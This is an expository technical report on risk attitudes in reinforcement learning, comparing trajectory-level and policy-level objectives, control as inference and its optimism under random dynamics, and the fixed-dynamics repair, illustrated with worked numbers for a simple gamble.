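# Risk attitude in reinforcement learning when the environment is random: optimising over trajectories and over policies

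## What the agent chooses and what the environment decides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a program can use rewards to learn how to act. The program, or *agent*, takes an action. Its surroundings, the *environment*, respond with a new situation and a number, the *reward*. Over many exchanges, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Reinforcement learning can train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models.

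Environments are often random. A robot that repeats the same movement from the same position may grip the cup once and drop it the next time. The agent's rule for comparing options must therefore rank certain rewards against uncertain ones, which gives the agent a *risk attitude* even if no designer chose one. The usual rule, maximising the average total reward, values a gamble at exactly its average. Other rules value gambles above or below their average, and some do so by accident because they optimise a probability distribution over entire sequences of events, which changes the odds of chance events along with the agent's choices, as though the agent controlled both.

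### States, actions and dynamics

Sutton and Barto (2018) define the basic terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, which describes the situation, and picks an *action*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that the environment will move to each possible next state, given the current state and action. Earlier history doesn't otherwise affect these probabilities, because the state must already include any history that is relevant.

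The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, a *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and the *return* is the total reward along a trajectory.

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery may drain it, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The robot chooses whether to search, but the environment determines whether the search drains the battery.

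Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes the motors of a robot's own arm. The boundary depends on what the agent controls, so knowing more about the environment does not move it. For example, knowing the exact odds of a roulette wheel gives a gambler no influence over the ball. The boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, so "the dynamics" always means the dynamics relative to a chosen set of actions.

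Randomness can come from the agent or from the environment. A policy may be random, for example by searching on half of all occasions, and the agent can change this randomness. It can't change *environment stochasticity*, which is the randomness in the dynamics.

### The probability of a trajectory

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on treating action as a problem of statistical inference, writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product. With s for states, a for actions and π for the policy:

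p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

The bar means "given". The agent chooses the π factors, and the environment determines the other factors, those for the starting state and each transition between states.

Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a high battery, a search drains the battery to low with probability 0.3, and a search on a low battery runs it flat with probability 0.4. If the policy searches half the time in either state, the trajectory "search, drop to low, search, go flat" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03. This rises to 0.12 if the policy always searches and falls to zero if it never searches on a low battery. No policy can raise it above 0.12, because the two transition probabilities multiply to 0.12 and the policy's action probabilities cannot exceed 1.

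### The example gamble

A much smaller problem, in which the agent makes one choice, is enough for comparing objectives. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and its variance is 0.2 × (4 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.8)² = 2.56.

Write q for the probability that the policy gives to the gamble. There are only three trajectories:

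| Trajectory | Agent's factor | Environment's factor | Probability when q = 0.5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − q | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gamble and win | q | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Gamble and lose | q | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The average return is (1 − q) + 0.8q, or 1 − 0.2q, which is highest at q = 0. An agent that maximises average return therefore declines the gamble.

For any nonzero q, losing is four times as likely as winning. A distribution that puts 0.5 on the safe trajectory, 0.4 on winning and 0.1 on losing has an average return of 2.1, which is higher than any policy can achieve. No policy can produce this distribution because it requires a gamble that wins four times in five, and this one wins once in five. A method that searches over distributions without this constraint can select one like it and use it to choose an action.

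### Three attitudes to risk

Economists describe risk attitudes through *expected utility*. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent ranks its options by their average utility. The justification is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, restate for reinforcement learning. It starts from preferences between lotteries and imposes four conditions:

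- any two lotteries are comparable;
- the preferences do not run in circles;
- if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle;
- mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, does not reverse it.

Preferences that meet all four conditions are equivalent to maximising the average of some utility function u. The theorem does not specify the shape of u as a function of the return, and that shape determines the attitude to risk.

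The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure return that an objective ranks equal to it. Under u(x) = x, the example gamble has an average utility of 0.8, so its certainty equivalent is also 0.8. Under u(x) = √x, the average utility is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4, so the certainty equivalent is 0.4² = 0.16. Under u(x) = x², the average utility is 0.2 × 4² = 3.2, so the certainty equivalent is √3.2, about 1.79.

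An objective is *risk-neutral* if the gamble's certainty equivalent equals its expected return, *risk-averse* if the certainty equivalent is lower, and *risk-seeking* if it is higher. So the square root is risk-averse here and the square is risk-seeking.

Risk attitude is determined by comparing the certainty equivalent with the gamble's mean of 0.8, not with the safe payment of 1. With u(x) = x^1.1, the certainty equivalent is about 0.93, so the agent is risk-seeking, yet it still prefers the sure 1. Declining the example gamble is thus compatible with all three attitudes, while only a risk-seeking agent can strictly prefer it. The choice therefore reveals little beyond strong risk-seeking, and finer distinctions require computing the certainty equivalent.

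### KL divergence, entropy and temperature

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions p and r it is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p/r. Take a policy that picks the safe action with probability 0.9, and compare it with an even split:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The KL divergence of p from r is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it generally changes if they are swapped. It is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that r rules out, a condition that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) spells out for the training of language-model agents. A KL penalty therefore allows p to reweight the outcomes that are possible under r, but not to give probability to any others.

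*Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is. For the same policy:

H = −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

An even split over two actions has entropy ln 2, about 0.69, and the divergence above is ln 2 minus the policy's entropy. A bonus for entropy and a penalty for departing from an even split are therefore equivalent, up to a constant.

*Temperature*, here β, is the number by which rewards are divided before exponentiation. It sets how sharply the exponential separates a reward of 1 from a reward of 0:

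e^(1/1) ≈ 2.7 at temperature 1, and e^(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4 at temperature 0.5

The same number can also serve as a penalty. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) studies an objective equal to the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a *reference policy*, the policy from which departures are penalised. When a language model is fine-tuned, the reference is the model before fine-tuning.

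With an even split as the reference, the policy that picks the safe action nine times in ten has an average return of 0.98. At temperature 1 its score is 0.98 − 0.37 = 0.61, well below the reference policy's score of 0.9, which includes no penalty for departure. At temperature 0.1 its score is 0.94, higher than the reference policy's.

### Which factors an objective lets vary

A *policy-level objective* lets only the action probabilities vary and keeps the dynamics at their true values. Liu's penalised reward and plain average return are both examples. A *trajectory-level objective* optimises or conditions a distribution over whole trajectories, so the probabilities of chance outcomes can shift too. One way to do this is to weight each trajectory by the exponential of its return.

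*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) treats the policy and the transition probabilities as separate variables to optimise, each with its own KL penalty. The sign of the penalty on the transitions determines whether the agent is optimistic and risk-seeking or pessimistic and risk-averse.

The example gamble shows how a risk attitude can arise from this. Suppose the objective is average return, but the probability of winning can move away from 0.2, with a penalty of one unit of reward per unit of KL divergence. Moving it to 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22 and raises the gamble's mean from 0.8 to 2, for a net score of 1.78 (0.5 is not the optimal probability, so a higher score is possible). The safe action's outcome is certain, so its score stays at 1 and the agent gambles.

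In the pessimistic version, the odds move against the agent, and the divergence is added to the gamble's score. With a winning probability of 0.1, the mean is 0.4 and the divergence adds about 0.04, so the gamble scores at most 0.44, far below its true average. In both the optimistic and pessimistic versions, the reward enters linearly, so the risk attitude comes entirely from the movable odds and not from a curved utility function.

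Levine explains the optimistic case in much the same way. The method amounts to assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with even a little of that control would use it to remove the unlikely but terrible outcomes of risky actions. In the real environment, the agent has no such control. In the example, the agent that counted on even odds still wins only one time in five and averages 0.8 when it could have had 1.

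This problem arises only when the dynamics are stochastic. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to exactly one next state, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and a KL penalty rules out changing it. Liu likewise says that, under stochastic dynamics, exactly conditioning trajectories on success changes the dynamics and becomes risk-seeking, while the version that keeps the true dynamics leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. A method with this fault can therefore look sound if it is tested only in deterministic environments.

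### Utilities over whole trajectories

The names can be misleading, because a utility function that takes a whole trajectory as its argument does not make the objective trajectory-level in the sense above.

Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with entire trajectories as the outcomes, so the utility can depend on anything that happened along the way, including the order of events. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that a reward that depends on the entire history generally requires complete memory of that history. Defining utility over trajectories doesn't change the transition probabilities. In Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh's set-up, these probabilities affect the definition of the utility only by determining which trajectories are possible. They are used again to evaluate a policy, whose value is the average utility of the trajectories it generates.

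*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One of them is an arbitrary function f from trajectories to real numbers. A policy's score is the average of f over trajectories sampled by running that policy in the environment. In this report's terms, this is a policy-level objective for any f.

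The squared return from earlier is such a function. It makes the agent take the example gamble, with a certainty equivalent of 1.79, and the calculation uses the true winning probability of 0.2. Subramani and colleagues also list objectives that score the whole lottery over trajectories that a policy produces, and such objectives can penalise variance. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the mean values the gamble at 0.8 − 0.256 = 0.544. This objective is risk-averse and also uses the true winning probability.

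An agent that squares its returns and an agent that overestimates its luck will both pick the gamble, so their choices alone don't distinguish them. The first knows the wheel's odds but gives extra weight to large wins, while the second values returns in the ordinary way but gets the odds wrong. To distinguish them, one has to write out the trajectory probability in the objective, check whether the optimisation can change any factor other than π, and compute the certainty equivalent to compare with 0.8. The designer can then decide whether the resulting risk attitude is wanted. There may be good reasons for a non-neutral one, for example in a controller that must avoid rare disasters even if that lowers its average return.

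## Inferring actions from the assumption of success

Planning usually starts with the possible actions and works out what return each would bring. *Control as inference* instead assumes that the episode went well, works out how probable each action was given that assumption, and uses those probabilities as the policy. Its appeal is that planning can then use the standard tools of statistics. Levine derives the method in full, including the step at which it becomes risk-seeking.

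### The optimality variable

Inference needs an event to condition on, and a reward is only a number. Levine therefore attaches a yes-or-no variable O to every time step and sets the probability of a yes to the exponential of the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A yes labels the step "optimal", though the action need not be the best one available. A higher reward makes that label exponentially more likely. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the formula requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the resulting policy.

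Now suppose that every step of an episode got the label. The probabilities multiply across steps, so the exponentials of the rewards combine into the exponential of the return. Bayes' rule then gives the *trajectory posterior*, the probability of each trajectory given success at every step:

p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) × exp(return of τ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the true dynamics and the reference policy. The reference policy gives the action probabilities before any conditioning. Levine uses a uniform one, which loses no generality because the reward can include any other initial preference among actions.

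### Working backwards from the last step

To act, the agent needs the probability of each action in each state, and *backward messages* supply it. Write m(s, a) for the probability that all steps from now on are optimal, given state s and action a. Write m(s) for the same probability before the agent has picked an action. The calculation runs from the end of the episode to the start:

1. At the last step, m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).
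2. Averaging m(s, a) over the reference policy's actions gives m(s).
3. One step earlier, m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × E[m(s′)], where E averages over the next state s′ under the true dynamics.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat back to the start. In every state, the new probability of an action is its reference probability times m(s, a)/m(s).

Earlier steps drop out, because once the state is known, past success carries no further information about the current action.

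Taking logarithms makes the messages look like the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning, which score actions (Q) and states (V) by the reward still to come. With Q(s, a) = log m(s, a) and V(s) = log m(s), step 3 becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

The ordinary rule, the *Bellman backup*, is r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], the reward now plus the average value of the next state. The two rules agree when only one next state is possible. When there are several, the new rule averages the exponentials of their values, so the best next state can dominate the result even if the others are likely and terrible. Levine describes these values as optimistic and the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

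If some next state has value v and probability p, then log E[exp V] is at least v + ln p. For a state with one chance in a thousand, this optimistic estimate is therefore at least about v − 6.9, however bad the other outcomes are.

### The gamble, given success

At temperature 1, the messages for the two actions in the example gamble are

safe: e¹ ≈ 2.72

gamble: 0.2 × e⁴ + 0.8 × e⁰ ≈ 11.72

The gamble's certainty equivalent is log 11.72 ≈ 2.46, about three times its mean of 0.8. With a uniform reference policy, the agent gambles with probability 11.72/(11.72 + 2.72) ≈ 0.81.

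Counting episodes shows where this comes from. Take 1,000 episodes in which the agent tosses a coin to choose, and subtract the largest reward, 4, so that the exponentials are genuine probabilities:

| Trajectory | Episodes | Chance of the success label | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0.050 | 24.9 |
| Gamble and win | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Gamble and lose | 400 | 0.018 | 7.3 |

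About 107 of the 132 successful episodes were gambles (81%), and 100 of those 107 gambles won (93%). Both figures are correct for the successful episodes, but in future episodes the agent can choose only how often it gambles, not how often it wins. If it gambles 81% of the time, it still wins one gamble in five and averages 0.84. The coin toss averaged 0.90, so conditioning on success has lowered the agent's average return.

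Making the loss much larger hardly changes the agent's behaviour. If the reward for losing is −100 instead of 0, the gamble's mean falls to −79.2, but its certainty equivalent falls only from 2.46 to 2.39, and the agent still gambles with probability 0.80.

### Conditioning changes the odds as well as the actions

When Levine writes the conditioned trajectory distribution as a product, the condition appears in every factor, including those for the starting state and the transitions. The transition probabilities become

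p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) × m(s′) / E[m(s′)]

For the gamble, this turns a winning probability of 0.2 into 0.2 × 54.6/11.72 ≈ 0.93.

The certainty equivalent, 2.46, is also the best net score in the earlier problem of movable odds, where a shift to 0.5 gave 1.78. Moving the odds to 0.93 achieves it, with a mean of 3.73 and a KL penalty of 1.27. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* states that, in general, the logarithm of the average exponential of the payoff equals the highest available value of the mean payoff minus the KL penalty, and that the best distribution is the original one reweighted by the exponential of the payoff. We can therefore describe this agent equally well as having an exponential utility and the true odds, or as having a linear utility and treating the odds as movable.

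Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, identify the control problem that the conditioned policy solves when the dynamics are random, which had been unclear for some time. They fit a policy to the trajectory posterior while keeping the true dynamics, and measure the misfit with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence and has an adjustable parameter, here η. Minimising the misfit is equivalent to minimising a quantity that, for small η, is roughly the average cost plus η/2 times the variance of the cost. (The cost includes a term for the randomness of the policy.) Variance is therefore penalised when η is positive and favoured when it is negative. As η goes to 0 the problem becomes risk-neutral, which is the usual repair, and as η goes to −1 the optimal policy becomes the conditioned one.

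### The weight acts as the utility

Bayes' rule also applies when the chance of the success label is proportional to a non-negative weight w(τ) that isn't exponential. Conditioning on success then multiplies each action's reference probability by the average weight of the trajectories that follow it. The agent is ranking actions by average w, which is expected utility with w in place of u, so the shape of w determines the attitude to risk.

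| Weight on a trajectory | Average for the gamble | Value for the safe action | Certainty equivalent | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the return | 11.72 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 0.81 |
| Square of the return | 3.2 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.76 |
| The return itself | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Square root of the return | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

So conditioning on success isn't risk-seeking as such, and with the square root it is risk-averse.

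Distorted odds in the posterior do not prove risk-seeking either. Under the last three weights, a losing trajectory has weight 0, so the posterior chance of winning is 1, even further from the true chance than 0.93. Yet weighting by the return is exactly risk-neutral. This is because a weight equal to the return is the exponential of the return's logarithm, so in Levine's construction the reward would be that logarithm. A logarithmic reward is risk-averse, and overestimating the chance of winning exactly cancels that aversion.

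Weighting by the return is easy with one choice and one payoff, but takes more care with many steps, because rewards add while probabilities of joint success multiply. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) describes a solution by Toussaint and colleagues. They rescale each reward into a probability of success, then pick one time step at random and check for success only there. Later steps are less likely to be picked, which reproduces *discounting*, the common practice of counting later rewards for less. The overall chance of success is then proportional to the discounted sum of rewards. Levine's variable must instead be yes at every step, which puts the return inside an exponential. Whether success is required at every step or at one random step determines whether the agent is risk-seeking or risk-neutral.

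### Repeated conditioning

The conditioned policy can serve as the reference policy for another round of conditioning. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by the ratio of the two average weights. The ratio is 11.72/2.72 ≈ 4.31 for exponential weights and 0.8 for weights equal to the return.

| Round | Gambling, exponential weights | Average return | Log of the average exponential | Gambling, return weights | Average return |
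|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 2.31 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 2.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 2.45 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The table shows that, with exponential weights, more rounds bring the agent closer to always gambling. The average return falls, while the quantity that the procedure actually improves, shown in the fourth column, rises towards 2.46. The risk-seeking after a single round therefore does not come from stopping too early.

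For a single choice, no round can lower the policy's average weight. If W is an action's average weight, the policy's average of W after a round equals the old average of W² divided by the old average of W. This is at least the old average of W, because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. The average stops rising only when all the actions still in use have the same W. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

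Longer problems need repeated conditioning. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* credits Lefebvre (2024) with showing that this procedure is an instance of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical algorithm. Here it alternates between computing the trajectory posterior under the current policy and refitting the policy to that posterior. The aim is to find the policy that makes success most probable, and Lefebvre showed that the policies converge to the solution of risk-seeking optimal control, which maximises the average exponential of the return.

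The same paper also gives its own argument that no round makes the policy worse by the risk-seeking standard. Each round minimises a substitute for the risk-sensitive cost, formed by adding a penalty for leaving the current policy. The substitute equals the risk-sensitive cost at the current policy and is never below it elsewhere, so a step that lowers the substitute can't raise the risk-sensitive cost. The argument doesn't rule out getting stuck before the best policy, so Lefebvre's convergence result is stronger.

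*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) had already pointed out that the policy under which success is most probable need not be the optimal control policy, and attributed this to a bound that is not always tight. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the two differ only when the outcome is random. Both are 1 for the safe action, but for the gamble they are 2.46 and 0.8, so the gamble ranks above the safe action by the first measure and below it by the second.

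The gap shrinks if the rewards are small. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (2023) multiplies costs by a factor before exponentiating them and notes that the objective becomes risk-neutral as the factor goes to zero. Dividing the example's rewards by 10, which is the same as using a temperature of 10, lowers the gamble's certainty equivalent to 0.94. This is below 1, so repeated conditioning now ends at the safe action. However, each round lowers the odds of gambling by only 0.6%, so halving them takes 112 rounds.

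*Reward-weighted regression* reaches the safe action without any such tuning. It refits the policy to the agent's own past actions, weighting each by the return. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that it converges to the best possible policy when the policy is stored exactly, without an approximation such as a neural network. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this update is the same as repeated success conditioning, and that the proof assumes every reward is strictly positive and the initial policy gives every action some probability. After enough rounds, the shortfall from the optimum stays below a bound that shrinks geometrically.

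The example's losing payoff of 0 violates the assumption about rewards, but the update still works because both actions have a positive average payoff. Adding 1 to every payoff would satisfy the assumption. The odds of gambling would then be multiplied by 1.8/2 = 0.9 each round instead of 0.8, so the agent would take longer to reach the same policy. With exponential weights, an added constant cancels out.

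### When the inference is right

**Deterministic dynamics.** If each action has only one possible outcome, the posterior has no randomness to distort. Suppose a sure payment of 0.8 replaces the gamble. After one round of conditioning, the probability of choosing it is 0.45, so the safe payment of 1 is more likely to be chosen. More rounds drive the probability of choosing 0.8 to zero. *Deterministic Trajectory Optimization through Probabilistic Optimal Control* (Filabadi, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2024) presents two planning algorithms for this case, whose repeated updates converge to the optimal deterministic policy.

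A random policy makes the return uncertain even in a deterministic environment, but Ito and Kashima prove that this randomness does not reintroduce the problem. With their penalty on the policy's log-probabilities, the same policy is optimal for every η above −1, from risk-seeking through neutral to risk-averse.

**Success that really is binary.** If the agent owes 4 tonight and anything less is useless, only the gamble can succeed, and conditioning on a payoff of 4 selects it with probability 1. If the agent owes 1, the safe action always succeeds and the gamble succeeds one time in five. The probability of gambling is then 0.17 after one round of conditioning and approaches zero with repeated conditioning. Conditioning needs no correction in either case because the weight it uses is the utility.

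Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, propose specifying tasks this way. The reward becomes the log-probability that an event occurs, and the designer chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at one given step, or at least once. Keeping a unicycle upright is an every-step goal, while reaching a destination is usually an at-least-once goal. For the every-step version, they obtain the same backup as Levine and also warn that it is risk-seeking under random dynamics.

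That warning applies when the log-probabilities stand in for rewards that are meant to add up. If the designer cares about the probability of the event, the optimistic backup is the accurate one. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The old route delivers the parcel with probability 0.5. The new route is clear with probability 0.6 and otherwise blocked. Delivery is certain if it is clear and has probability 0.01 if it is blocked, so the new route succeeds more often, with probability 0.604. A risk-neutral agent that averages log-probabilities would score the new route at −1.84 and the old route at −0.69, so it would choose the old route, which delivers fewer parcels.

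Even here, a single round of conditioning computes the chance of success as if the agent will follow the reference policy from the next step on. For example, an agent might choose between a fair coin toss and a room with ten buttons, one of which always wins. A reference policy that chooses uniformly at random wins one time in ten in the room, so the conditioned policy enters it with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17, even though it always presses the winning button once inside. Repeating the conditioning corrects this, because the room counts as a sure win from the second round on. The probability of entering rises from 0.17 to 0.29, 0.44 and 0.62, and approaches 1.

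**Transitions that the agent can change for a penalty.** *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* discusses two formulations in which the agent does control the odds, the path-integral control of Kappen (2005) and the linearly solvable decision problems of Todorov (2006). In both, the environment follows its *passive dynamics* if left alone, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the controlled dynamics and the passive ones. A gambler who could rig the game under this penalty should do what the posterior describes and raise the winning probability from 0.2 to 0.93. The average winnings would then be 3.73, or 2.46 after subtracting the penalty of 1.27. Ito and Kashima object that the agent usually can't set the transition probabilities as it likes, and for most environments they are clearly right.

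People still use the formulation outside its proper domain because it is so convenient to compute. If z(s) = exp V(s), the backup becomes

z(s) = E[exp(r(s, a)) × z(s′)]

with the average taken over the reference policy's actions and the passive dynamics. This equation is linear in z, whereas the usual Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions. It follows that z can be estimated by running the reference policy many times and averaging the exponential of the return. In the 1,000 coin-toss episodes, the estimate is (500 × 2.72 + 100 × 54.6 + 400 × 1)/1,000 ≈ 7.22. Solutions can also be combined. If the exponential of the final reward is a weighted sum of the exponentials for several simpler tasks, then the optimal policy in each state is a mixture of the policies for those tasks.

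In the framework of *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, these shortcuts require equal penalties on the policy and the transitions, and a risk-seeking attitude. In a random environment where the agent cannot change the transition probabilities, using the linear equation therefore makes the agent optimistic. Under deterministic dynamics, the linear equation is available without this optimism, as Ito and Kashima show, because it stays linear without assuming that the agent controls the transitions.

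## Holding the environment's dynamics fixed

Conditioning on success goes wrong in a random environment because it changes the transition probabilities as well as the action probabilities. The usual fix, which Levine derives, is to look for the distribution closest to the trajectory posterior among those the agent could produce. Every transition in that distribution must have its true probability, so only the policy can vary.

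### Cancelling the transition factors

Take a uniform reference policy and temperature 1. When a policy π runs in the real environment, a trajectory's probability is the product of the environment's factors and the π factors. The trajectory posterior has the exponential of the return in place of the π factors. The KL divergence of the policy's distribution from the posterior is the average, over the trajectories that π really produces, of the logarithm of their ratio. The starting factor and all the transition factors appear in both, so they cancel. Each step leaves log π(a|s) − r(s, a), and there is a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

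E[sum over steps of r(s, a) − log π(a|s)]

which is the expected return plus the entropy of the agent's action choices. The logarithm has undone the exponential, so the return enters as a plain average, and that makes the objective risk-neutral.

If the fitted distribution could have its own transition probabilities, the factors would no longer match and terms in log p(s′|s, a) would stay in the objective. Levine points out that these terms are awkward for a *model-free* agent, which learns from sampled transitions without knowing their probabilities. Fixing the dynamics removes the terms, so the agent can optimise the objective using only samples.

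Statisticians call this procedure *structured variational inference*. It approximates a complicated distribution with the best member of a restricted family, which here contains the distributions that some policy can produce. Levine notes that the family can be restricted further, for example to policies that a given neural network can represent or that see only part of the state.

### The new backup

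The best policy again comes from working backwards:

1. At the last step, the agent maximises the average of r(s, a) − log π(a|s). The best choice is π(a|s) = exp(r(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp r(s, a) over actions. With this choice, the step is worth exactly V(s).
2. One step earlier, the future is worth V(s′), and the environment draws s′ from the true dynamics. This gives Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].
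3. V(s) is now the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over actions, and π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Steps 2 and 3 repeat back to the start.

This backup has E[V(s′)] where the optimistic backup had log E[exp V(s′)]. The exponentials now appear only in the sum over actions. They are harmless there because the agent really can shift probability towards its better actions.

### The gamble at different temperatures

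If the agent gambles with probability q, its expected return is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.8. The objective is this return plus the entropy of the choice, so the gamble affects it only through its mean return of 0.8. The best q is e^0.8/(e^0.8 + e^1) ≈ 0.45.

The agent still takes the gamble, the worse option, with probability 0.45. The two options differ by only 0.2, and at temperature 1 the bonus for spreading probability evenly outweighs so small a loss. The agent is risk-neutral, because it would choose a sure payment of 0.8 in place of the gamble equally often, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is exactly its mean. The randomness nearly disappears when the difference between the options is large. If losing pays −100 instead of 0, the probability of gambling falls to about 10⁻³⁵, whereas the agent that conditions on success still gambles with probability 0.80.

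Changing the temperature separates the two effects:

| Temperature | Certainty equivalent, conditioning on success | Probability of gambling | Certainty equivalent, fixed dynamics | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 3.84 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

With fixed dynamics, the temperature scales the entropy bonus and doesn't change the value of the gamble. Levine observes that as the temperature falls to zero, the policy approaches the one that maximises average return. Under conditioning, lowering the temperature makes the agent's choices less random but also makes the agent more optimistic, so it becomes more likely to pick the wrong option.

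### When a divergence between trajectories is harmless

The repair itself minimises a KL divergence between distributions over trajectories, so such divergences can't be at fault in general. A lemma in Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, makes this exact. It concerns the penalised objective, expected return minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Call the best policy for this objective π*, and call the amount by which another policy π scores below it the *shortfall* of π. Then

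shortfall of π = β × KL(trajectories under π, trajectories under π*)

Both trajectory distributions come from running a policy in the true environment. The lemma holds for every π, including policies that depend on the whole history.

The proof depends on separating luck from merit. At every step, the best policy satisfies β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding this up along a trajectory makes the intermediate values cancel and leaves

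β log(probability under π* / probability under π_ref) = return − luck − V(s₁)

where *luck* is the total amount by which the next states turned out better than their average. Given the state and the action, no policy can influence the next state, so luck averages to zero under every policy. Taking the average under π and adding its own penalty for departing from the reference gives the lemma. Liu handles discounting by letting each episode end at random after any step. The probability of ending belongs to the environment, so it cancels too.

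The equation for luck also describes the repair. π* reweights each reference trajectory by the exponential of its return in a deterministic environment, and by the exponential of its return minus its luck in a random one. A winning gamble returns 4, of which 3.2 is luck, while a losing gamble returns 0 and its luck is −0.8. Both therefore get the weight e^0.8, and the odds of winning to losing stay at one to four.

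In the example, with temperature 1 and an even split as the reference, the best policy gambles with probability 0.45 and scores 0.905. A policy that always gambles has an average return of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.693, so it scores 0.107, a shortfall of 0.80. This shortfall equals the policy's divergence from the best policy, ln(1/0.45). The policy obtained by conditioning on success has a shortfall of 0.28.

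What matters, then, is the target and the direction of the divergence. Among real policies, the divergence from the trajectory posterior is always 1.07 larger than the divergence from the trajectories of π*, so both give the same ranking. That extra 1.07 is the part of the posterior that no policy can match, because it consists of good luck. Reversing the divergence, so that the average runs over the target's trajectories instead of the agent's, breaks the agreement:

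| Target | Gambling, average over the agent's trajectories | Gambling, average over the target's trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory posterior | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Trajectories of π* in the true environment | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the reversed case, the best fit copies the target's action frequencies. If the target is the posterior, the fitted policy takes the posterior's risky actions, but they succeed less often than they do in the posterior. Under a target that respects the environment's dynamics, risky actions succeed only as often as they do in the environment, so either direction is safe.

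### Learning rewards from demonstrations

The same mistake and repair appear in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A common approach describes behaviour by features, such as the length of a route or its number of turns, and requires the model's average features to match the demonstrator's. Many models still fit, so the *principle of maximum entropy* is used to select the one whose probabilities are most spread out, which adds the fewest assumptions to the data.

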